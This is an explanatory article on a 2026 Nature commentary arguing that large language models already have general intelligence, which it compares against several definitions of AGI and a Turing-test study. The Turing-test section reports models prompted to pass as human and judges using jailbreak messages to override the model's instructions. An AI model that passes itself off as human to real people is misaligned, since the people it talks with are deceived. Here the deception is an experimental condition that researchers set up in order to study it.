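# The 2026 Nature commentary arguing that current AI has human-level general intelligence

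## What did the Nature commentary claim?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with general intelligence, as opposed to one that can only do a single task such as playing chess. People disagree about how much ability that takes. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a commentary in the scientific journal *Nature* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are already AGI. The commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, is on pages 36 to 40 of volume 650. The printed issue is dated 5 February, but the commentary was online by 3 February, when the philosophy blog Leiter Reports posted an open discussion of it, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026).

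*Nature* invited the piece for its Comment section, according to Erika Johnson, who wrote UC San Diego's account of it. A Comment is an opinion article, not a research paper, and the authors drew on results that were already public. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post that disputes the argument, remarks on how quickly the authors pass over some issues but does not fault them for it, because the format leaves little room.

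Johnson presents the authors as four UC San Diego faculty members who had discussed the question for about a year. Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science with a further degree in mathematics. UC San Diego's *Eddy Keming Chen* page lists his interests, which range from quantum mechanics to the foundations of AI. Belkin is a computer scientist who works on the theory of machine learning. Bergen holds a joint post in linguistics and computer science and studies how language models work. Danks was professor of data science, philosophy and policy, with research on the ethics of AI and on how humans and machines reason about causes. He took up a chair at the University of Virginia in January 2026, as The Cavalier Daily's *David Danks — professor of AI ethics and philosophy — arrives at the University* (2026) confirms. Some accounts therefore correctly place him at Virginia at the time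 of publication, although the collaboration took place while he was at San Diego.

### Language models, benchmarks and AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. Its training starts with prediction. Software splits a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this over much of the text on the internet gives the network a detailed statistical model of language. To write, the network produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. The size of the network turned out to matter a great deal. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026),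 a paper sceptical of claims to general intelligence, cites the 2020 finding that a model with 175 billion parameters could learn a new task from a few examples.

"Next-word predictor" is a fair description of only the first stage of a recent LLM's training. According to a contributor to the discussion at Leiter Reports, developers have since added training on worked examples of following instructions, training on human ratings of the model's answers, and long practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. In that practice, the model writes out its reasoning, and the training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that tend to lead to correct answers. Many current models also take in images and sound.

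Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) names several standard ones: MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). People commonly treat high scores across such a collection as evidence of general intelligence, and low scores as evidence against it. But one participant at Leiter Reports warns that questions and answers leak into the training text, in which case a model may have memorised what it appears to work out. Another notes that researchers built a harder test of 2,500 questions, Humanity's Last Exam, because leading models had scored above 90 percent on MMLU, too high for it to distinguish between them.

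The term AGI is used loosely. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* gives roughly the ordinary meaning, a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, and reserves "superintelligence" for AI that has gone beyond human understanding and control. Emory University (2025) reports that some major laboratories now apply the term AGI to a program that equals or beats human experts at specific tasks, a much lower bar than the humanoid robots of superhuman intelligence that people once had in mind. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* found that specialists in computing, cognitive science, policy and ethics often understand the term differently. Two people can therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

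### Turing's game

Chen and the other authors begin with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

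Researchers now usually use "Turing test" to mean a simpler contest in which one person and one machine each try to convince an interrogator that they are the human. They communicate by typing, so the interrogator can't see or hear them but can ask about any subject. In a test that a separate group at UC San Diego reported in March 2025, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time.

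Turing's paper supports a thesis about general intelligence less directly than its place in the commentary might suggest. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the commentary by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran points out that Turing hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title. Turing asks whether machines can think. Easwaran also doubts that Turing would have shared the commentary's starting assumption about people. The four authors have to make their own case for moving from a conversational game to a broad capacity for cognitive work.

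### The argument

In numbered form, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. We credit individual people with it on the evidence of how they behave, converse and solve problems.
3. Evidence that is good enough for a person is good enough for a machine.
4. Current LLMs supply evidence of this kind that is as strong as what we accept from people, or stronger.
5. So current LLMs have general intelligence too.

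The commentary explicitly assumes that people have general intelligence. In a passage that Easwaran quotes, it acknowledges the view that nobody has it, humans included, and calls that view coherent, but sets it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Chen's wording of the conclusion for Johnson makes the comparison with humans explicit: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Someone who thinks that human ability is a bundle of separate skills could accept this comparison and still decline to call either humans or LLMs generally intelligent. *Turing cycles* comes close to that position. It objects that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the commentary's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

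The claim about how we judge people describes everyday practice. An examiner or employer does not look inside a candidate's head to check for understanding. The commentary, as quoted by Daily Nous, adds that "no single test is definitive" and that evidence builds up over many encounters.

The argument then moves from people to machines, a step its conclusion depends on. Even if people are intelligent, we know this from their behaviour, and LLMs behave just as well, behaviour could still be a good sign of intelligence in people and a bad one in LLMs, because we know other relevant things about each. Vannacci (2026) criticises this step in *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* later printed. Vannacci objects that the authors treat people and LLMs as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs, even though engineers built one of them and know the principle on which it runs. The authors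 defend the step by appealing to fairness. They think that demanding more of a machine than of a person shows a bias in favour of humans, and they regard several familiar objections to machine intelligence as cases of this bias.

The February 2026 commentary sorts the evidence from LLMs into a "cascade" of three increasingly demanding levels. According to Johnson, a system at the Turing-test level shows basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The commentary claimed that the leading LLMs had reached the first two levels, and that this was already more than we ask of other people. Few people have won a medal in a mathematical olympiad, but we still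 consider the others generally intelligent.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, reports that the commentary relies on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for all the available evidence. "The evidence is clear" in its title therefore expresses the claim that real general intelligence explains the record of these systems better than any rival account. Because the argument is not a deductive proof, new evidence can strengthen or weaken it, and a good rival explanation can weaken it even if every item in the record is accurate. Feser thinks inference to the best explanation is the wrong way to approach the question.

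The commentary also makes a claim about why so many experts reject a case that the authors consider straightforward. In the abstract for a public talk, Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chen describes the causes as "part conceptual, part emotional, and part commercial". The conceptual part is confusion over what the term requires. The emotional part is the threat to human uniqueness, which Belkin, speaking to Johnson, compared with the shocks that Copernicus and Darwin delivered. On the commercial part, the authors believe that industry leaders choose their criteria by what would be profitable, such as perfect reliability or instant learning, and that these criteria have little to do with intelligence. These causes may explain some sceptics' views, but whether the sceptics are wrong depends only on the numbered argument.

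### What the authors do not claim

The commentary does not claim that LLMs are perfect or can do everything. Chen told Johnson that people commonly imagine AGI as a system that knows everything and solves every problem, a description that fits no human. Experts make mistakes in their own fields and are beginners in most others.

The authors also do not claim that current AI is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans in almost every area. Chen complains that the debate often confuses superintelligence with general intelligence, and the authors' case does not depend on the superhuman level of their cascade. *Turing cycles* accepts that they keep the two ideas apart but argues that the label "AGI" works against them because it still brings to mind the thinking robots of science fiction.

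The word "human-level" in the title could also be misread as a claim that LLMs think the way people do. The authors argue that a generally intelligent system "need not replicate human cognitive architecture", in a sentence that Feser quotes, because intelligence depends on what a system can do and different materials can support it. They even call the intelligence of LLMs alien. One reader at Leiter Reports took this to mean that they never credit LLMs with *human* intelligence, which seems right, since "human-level" describes how much ability a system has, not how the system produces it. The authors also concede, in a passage that Will Conner quotes at Daily Nous, that present LLMs do not form goals of their own or act unprompted, but they deny that intelligence requires this.

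The commentary seems to leave open whether LLMs are conscious. Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026), a sympathetic summary, observes that it does not confront the question. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, the commentary stresses that we cannot know what it is like to be an LLM, just as we cannot know another person's inner experience. It would therefore be a mistake to cite it as claiming either that LLMs are conscious or that they are not. Its argument does not depend on the answer, because it is based on behavior.

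Much of the piece consists of replies to critics. Mindplex counts ten objections, and the full list can be drawn from the accounts by Johnson and Daily Nous and the passages that readers quote there. Critics say that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine their training text without understanding it; have no internal model of the world; understand only words; have no body; lack agency; lack a sense of self; need far more data than a child to learn; "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence; fall short of the economic demands people place on them; and have an intelligence, if any, that is too alien to count.

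## What counts as human-level general intelligence?

The commentary starts from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." In a passage that Feser quotes, the four authors then explain general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability across several domains, and they list mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Depth means strong performance within those domains. A chess program lacks breadth, and someone who knows a technical term from every science but can't explain any of them lacks depth.

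The authors don't put a number on "sufficient" because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, as Daily Nous reports. They define it by clear cases instead. Humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though the calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Similarly, we can tell that some men are bald without knowing how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. But this method works less well far from the clear cases, and an LLM is far from both. It can discuss more subjects than any scholar, but having a conversation doesn't change its network.

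According to Johnson, the authors do not require perfection, mastery of every task, similarity to humans, or superintelligence. Perfection and superintelligence are easy to exclude, since no human has either. Nobody masters every task either, but that doesn't settle how many gaps a system may have, or which ones. Excluding similarity to humans is the most disputed choice, because many critics think that some human traits, such as learning from experience, are part of intelligence itself.

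The commentary's cascade of evidence, which rises from ordinary conversation through expert work to revolutionary discovery, ranks how strong the evidence for general intelligence is, not how intelligent the system is. On the commentary's view, a person who can only hold a conversation and read a newspaper already has general intelligence, and harder achievements just make it more difficult to doubt. But a system can perform extremely well at one kind of task and have no breadth, as a calculator does. Expert results therefore support the commentary's argument only if they come from many fields and the system can also handle ordinary tasks. The cascade's expert level partly allows for this, since it covers several fields and includes practical reasoning.

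### Which human?

The phrase "tasks that a human can do" is ambiguous. The definition could refer to what a typical adult can do, such as planning a week's meals; what the best experts in each field can do, such as translating a Finnish contract; or what humanity as a whole can do, such as designing an airliner, which takes a large company because nobody can do it alone. A machine could meet the first standard and fail the third.

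In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues raised the same problem about an older, similarly worded definition, asking "what tasks?" and "which people?" Some writers deal with this by splitting the term. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "weak" AGI for average human performance, "partial" AGI for expert performance at most tasks, and "full" AGI for a system that autonomously does roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or better.

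Chen and the other authors clearly mean an individual, but that choice doesn't settle whether current models qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also sets the bar at roughly the median human, and it describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough." The two works differ on how much of that human's range a machine has to cover.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without using humans as the yardstick. They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment.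 Almost any game, test or job fits this pattern. The agent's intelligence is its success across all such environments, with simple environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
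- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.
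- $\Sigma$ (capital sigma) means that we add up the weighted results for every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, has a very high $V$ for chess. But its total score is very low, because chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter show that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher, because it could learn a little in a huge number of environments. The formula captures the commentary's idea of breadth well.

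It is much less useful for deciding whether a real system is AGI. No program can calculate $K$ exactly for every environment, so the score can only be approximated by testing on a sample. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, admit that building a practical test this way is not straightforward. The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure length. The formula favours simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this reason. The formula also has no pass mark, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from our particular senses.

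### Ten domains and a score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The list has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to be AGI.

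| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
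| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without made-up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
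| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. Adaptation here means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong." In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts this explicit list with vaguer talk of a "wide range" of tasks.

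The total score is less reliable than the profile, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. A system could score 90 in total but zero for memory storage, and so have a kind of amnesia. They also point out that developers can hide a weakness by relying on a strength. For example, giving a model a very long text at the start of each session partly makes up for its inability to remember the previous session.

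The definition excludes what Hendrycks and colleagues call a superhuman aggregate, the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people, so its standard is an individual, as in the commentary. But most individuals would fall short of it, because they say a score of 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension tested, not just anyone with a degree. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but this wouldn't mean that the person lacks general intelligence. By the commentary's rule of fairness, a machine that lost points for the same reason shouldn't be judged to lack it either.

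### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance, which has five levels above "no AI":

1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
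4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results do not raise its rating. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" because these models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks. They thought "Competent AGI" best matched what people had usually meant by AGI.

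The percentiles used to define "Competent AGI" compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for instance, is ranked against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Most people speak only one or two languages, know little law or chemistry, and have never learned to program. Given a long list of skilled tasks, hardly anyone would match the median skilled adult on most of them. "Competent AGI" can therefore require more of a machine than we require of a person, even though the term sounds like it describes an average person.

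Another problem is that generality comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed several levels of generality, the fourth of which covers most human cognitive domains. DeepMind has since also moved towards a profile of abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and compare systems with human performance on each. Some of the tests for this did not exist yet, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build them.

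### Economic work and efficient learning

The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the best-known commercial definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A brilliant adviser that only answers questions would not qualify, because it isn't autonomous. Morris and colleagues see the appeal of a measurable standard, but they note that emotional intelligence and artistic creativity may have no clear price, and they think OpenAI's threshold corresponds to their Virtuoso level. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The commentary's four authors would agree, since they complain about criteria chosen for profit.

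OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses looser wording than the company's 2018 charter, describing systems "generally smarter than humans," and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles emphasize AGI less than the charter did.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not prepared for, rather than how much skill it has, according to the summary in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million, Chollet's definition makes the first far more intelligent. The commentary takes the opposite view, arguing in a passage quoted at Daily Nous that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given standard plays just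 as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess playing, but Chollet disputes that it is true of intelligence. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first promoted AGI, leans towards Chollet's view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would learn better from less reading.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles and games that people find easy and that memorisation does little to solve. Critics say such a benchmark may measure skill at one kind of puzzle. Defenders point out that the puzzles are diverse and that ordinary people solve them, so a failure probably reveals a real gap.

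### Grading GPT-5 under each definition

GPT-5's profile makes it a convenient test case. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The grades below illustrate how the definitions differ and don't assess today's systems.

GPT-5 probably meets the commentary's standard. Hendrycks and colleagues give it full marks in mathematics, reading and writing, and the science part of general knowledge, and good marks for reasoning. These areas are close to the domains that the commentary lists under breadth. But GPT-5 fails Hendrycks and colleagues' own standard, with a total of 57 points out of 100.

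The two verdicts depend on which abilities count as general intelligence. GPT-5 scores 36 out of 40 (90 percent) on general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning, but 21 out of 60 (35 percent) on the other six domains. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as what a good student shows in an exam will look at the first score, while someone who also counts remembering last week, following a film and reading a map will look at the total of 57 out of 100.

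DeepMind's levels give an answer in between. The points do not convert cleanly into percentiles, but GPT-5 is weak in too many domains to count as Competent on most tasks if we weight every domain equally. It might do better if we weighted tasks by how often office workers do them. Morris and colleagues also treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage counts heavily against it. "Emerging AGI" seems the right level, though someone could report that as a yes because the label includes "AGI".

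OpenAI's definition requires evidence about jobs, which the profile was never meant to provide. GPT-5 almost certainly fails it, because a system that cannot remember its colleagues' instructions from one week to the next is unlikely to outperform people at most work. GPT-5 would also get a low grade under Chollet's definition, judging by its zero for adaptation and half marks for induction, although those marks measure success and not efficiency. ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that its successor, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.43 percent on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, GPT-5's score would probably be well above Deep Blue's, but nobody can calculate it, and we would still have to decide whether it counts as human-level general intelligence.

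Aguilera Briones found a similar split when testing a stronger claim against these families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definition by task performance could support it, and only if one accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. Aguilera Briones regards the choice of tasks as the main weakness of such definitions, because the person making the claim usually picks them.

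It is fair to worry that the commentary's five domains happen to be ones where LLMs do well. The commentary does have a good answer to objections based on a single gap. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares a model's inability to recall earlier conversations with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doubts that such a deficit rules out general intelligence. We still call people generally intelligent if they have severe amnesia or are blind. But GPT-5 had many of these gaps at once, together with encyclopaedic knowledge. No human resembles that combination closely enough to serve as a clear case, so the comparison with humans is a much better reason to excuse any one gap than to excuse all of them together.

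### Objections to the commentary's definition

Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, finds something "shifty" in how the commentary uses the word "intelligence". It defines AGI by the tasks that humans can do, but when critics object that some of those tasks need a body, it attributes the objection to bias towards humans. Story finds this puzzling because the commentary's own definition is human-centred. He says a disembodied alien might be intelligent and still lack AGI under that definition, because it lacks motor control.

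The charge of inconsistency can be answered by pointing out that the commentary's definition covers only cognitive tasks. A definition can use humans to set how much ability is required without also requiring a humanlike body. Morris and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean non-physical and treat physical ability as a bonus. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that they drop six physical or sensory abilities from the human list they started with. However, the boundary between cognitive and physical tasks is not entirely clear. Hendrycks and colleagues still test how quickly a system can move a mouse pointer, and Morris and colleagues allow that some cognitive tasks may turn out to need experience of the physical world.

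Feser objects that the definition is circular. If a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, then defining intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks explains nothing. This objection works against the one-sentence definition but less well against the longer version, because one can recognise mathematics, translation or planning without first defining intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and name specific tests.

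Feser also thinks the definition is too broad, just as defining gold as "yellow metal" would be too broad because it would include pyrite, or fool's gold. The authors can reply that people identified gold by its clear cases long before anyone knew its chemistry, but chemistry later showed that some things that looked like gold were not. Feser believes the same has happened with AI, because he thinks intelligence essentially consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one to another. A system's inner workings matter if intelligence is like gold. A list of what the system can do is a reasonable place to start if intelligence is more like being a clock, which can run on springs or quartz as long as it keeps time.

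Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing shared the commentary's assumption about people. Turing had an exact idea of universality in computing, by which a universal machine can carry out any procedure that another computing machine can, given a description of that machine. Easwaran sees no sign that Turing applied this idea to intelligence. He thinks it is more natural to read Turing as treating intelligence as behaviour that suits a range of circumstances, and speed is presumably part of that. A universal machine imitating a faster one might take so long that it was much less intelligent.

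Easwaran is probably right about Turing, but conceding this does little harm to the commentary's argument, which depends on a premise about humans, not on what Turing believed. Whether that premise is true matters more. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences and quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun saying that human intelligence is "nowhere near general." If "general" means able to succeed in every possible environment, this is plainly correct, and LLMs don't qualify either. The commentary uses a weaker meaning, the breadth that people actually have, and needs to keep to it throughout.

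The last objection is that the commentary reaches its conclusion by using a weaker standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that recent writers have weakened it to good performance on benchmarks. They cite Legg and Hutter as evidence for the older meaning.

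Morris and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do the work of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. When Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized the term among computer scientists, they described a machine that could do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is very close to the commentary's starting point. Legg then co-wrote the 2007 formula and, later, both DeepMind frameworks, so his own definitions have varied a good deal. Some usage has also become more demanding. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued in 2023 that LLMs were already AGI, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

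Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger argument about learning. Gubrud wanted a system that could acquire general knowledge, Goertzel stressed open-ended learning, and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan described AGI in 2015 as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. The commentary's five domains concern what a system can already do. Its defenders can point out that an LLM does learn in one sense, because it can pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's message. But this learning does not change the network, and it is lost in the next conversation unless the user or another program supplies the examples again.

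## What does GPT-4.5's 73 percent Turing-test result show?

The best-known evidence for the Turing-test level of the commentary's cascade is GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 percent. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran the experiment. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the commentary, is a different person who also worked at UC San Diego. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in a scientific journal in May 2026, adds a longer test to the March 2025 results.

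### How the experiment worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom a judge had to identify. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and one to an AI system, and sent the first message in each. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and nobody could send two in a row. After five minutes, or sooner if ready, the judge chose which partner was the human, rated their confidence in the choice and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge had sent each partner only about four.

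GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with and without a persona, an invented character for the model to adopt. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played without one. The weakest system was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords in a message and answers by simple rules.

A system's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. The counts below combine the undergraduates and the Prolific workers. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true win rates consistent with the counts.

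| System | Judge chose the AI | Judge chose the person | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 185 | 69 | 72.8% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 139 | 108 | 56.3% | 50–62% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47 | 76 | 38.2% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 50 | 91 | 35.5% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 31 | 102 | 23.3% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 27 | 98 | 21.6% | 15–30% |

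### What 73 percent means

In each game, the judge had to pick one of two partners as the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona in 185 of 254 games (73 percent) and the real person in the other 69 (27 percent). Every verdict compared GPT-4.5 with one particular person, so the result does not mean that 73 percent of people would take it for a human if they met it alone.

The usual pass mark is a win rate of 50 percent, since judges who can't tell the person from the program should pick each about equally often. But judges who aren't trying will also produce a 50 percent rate, which is why Jones and Bergen included ELIZA. Judges picked the person over ELIZA in 77 percent of games, so most of them were paying attention and could spot a weak program within five minutes.

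GPT-4.5's 73 percent is too high to show that judges couldn't tell it from a person, since guessing would have produced a score near 50 percent. The judges must have noticed some difference between the model and the people but misinterpreted it. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right almost three times out of four. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could be called a failure. They think judges compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and AI systems write, and that GPT-4.5 fit their idea of a human better than most of the humans did. For the same reason, one real person might be chosen over another more than half the time. LLaMa's 56 percent looks closer to a true tie, but it is an average of 45 percent among the undergraduates and 65 percent among the Prolific participants.

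### The persona prompt

A prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Even without a persona, the prompt included the information that the model was entering a Turing test and instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules, some recent news and facts that the other players would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate.

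Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. This was fair because they then tested their choice in new games with preregistered hypotheses, but the 73 percent score applies to the model and prompt they selected, not to GPT-4.5 in general. They deny that the prompt disqualifies the model, arguing that every program needs instructions and that an LLM with none would lose by admitting it was AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

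A newer model seems to have overcome this weakness. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their own Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and avoids lists. Judges did no better than chance at telling this persona from a real person. ChatGPT 5.2's training text may have included accounts of the San Diego persona.

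### What the judges asked

Turing imagined an interrogator asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 percent of judges' conversations included small talk about the partner's day or job, and half included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Judges asked outright whether the partner was human in 19 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent.

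The most successful judges typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few people did this, and it's unclear whether these tactics worked or better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that such experiences are easy for models to imitate because their training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

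When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27 percent) or the flow of the conversation (23 percent). Some said they could just tell. Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on how a partner handled questions, or on something the partner didn't know. A model therefore has to hide much of its knowledge to pass. The games give the commentary's argument only limited support, because a judge who makes small talk and then decides based on writing style has hardly tested breadth or depth.

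The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers, and they were better judges. But their advantage appeared with almost every strategy, and it may have come from shared knowledge of campus slang and lunch spots. They still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69 percent of games. Age, knowledge of LLMs and regular use of chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy.

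### Turing's criterion and his prediction

Reports that a model has passed the Turing test often confuse Turing's criterion with his prediction. His criterion, which had no time limit, was that the judge should be wrong as often with a machine playing as in the original game between a man and a woman. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) both point out that this was a forecast about technology around the year 2000, not a pass mark.

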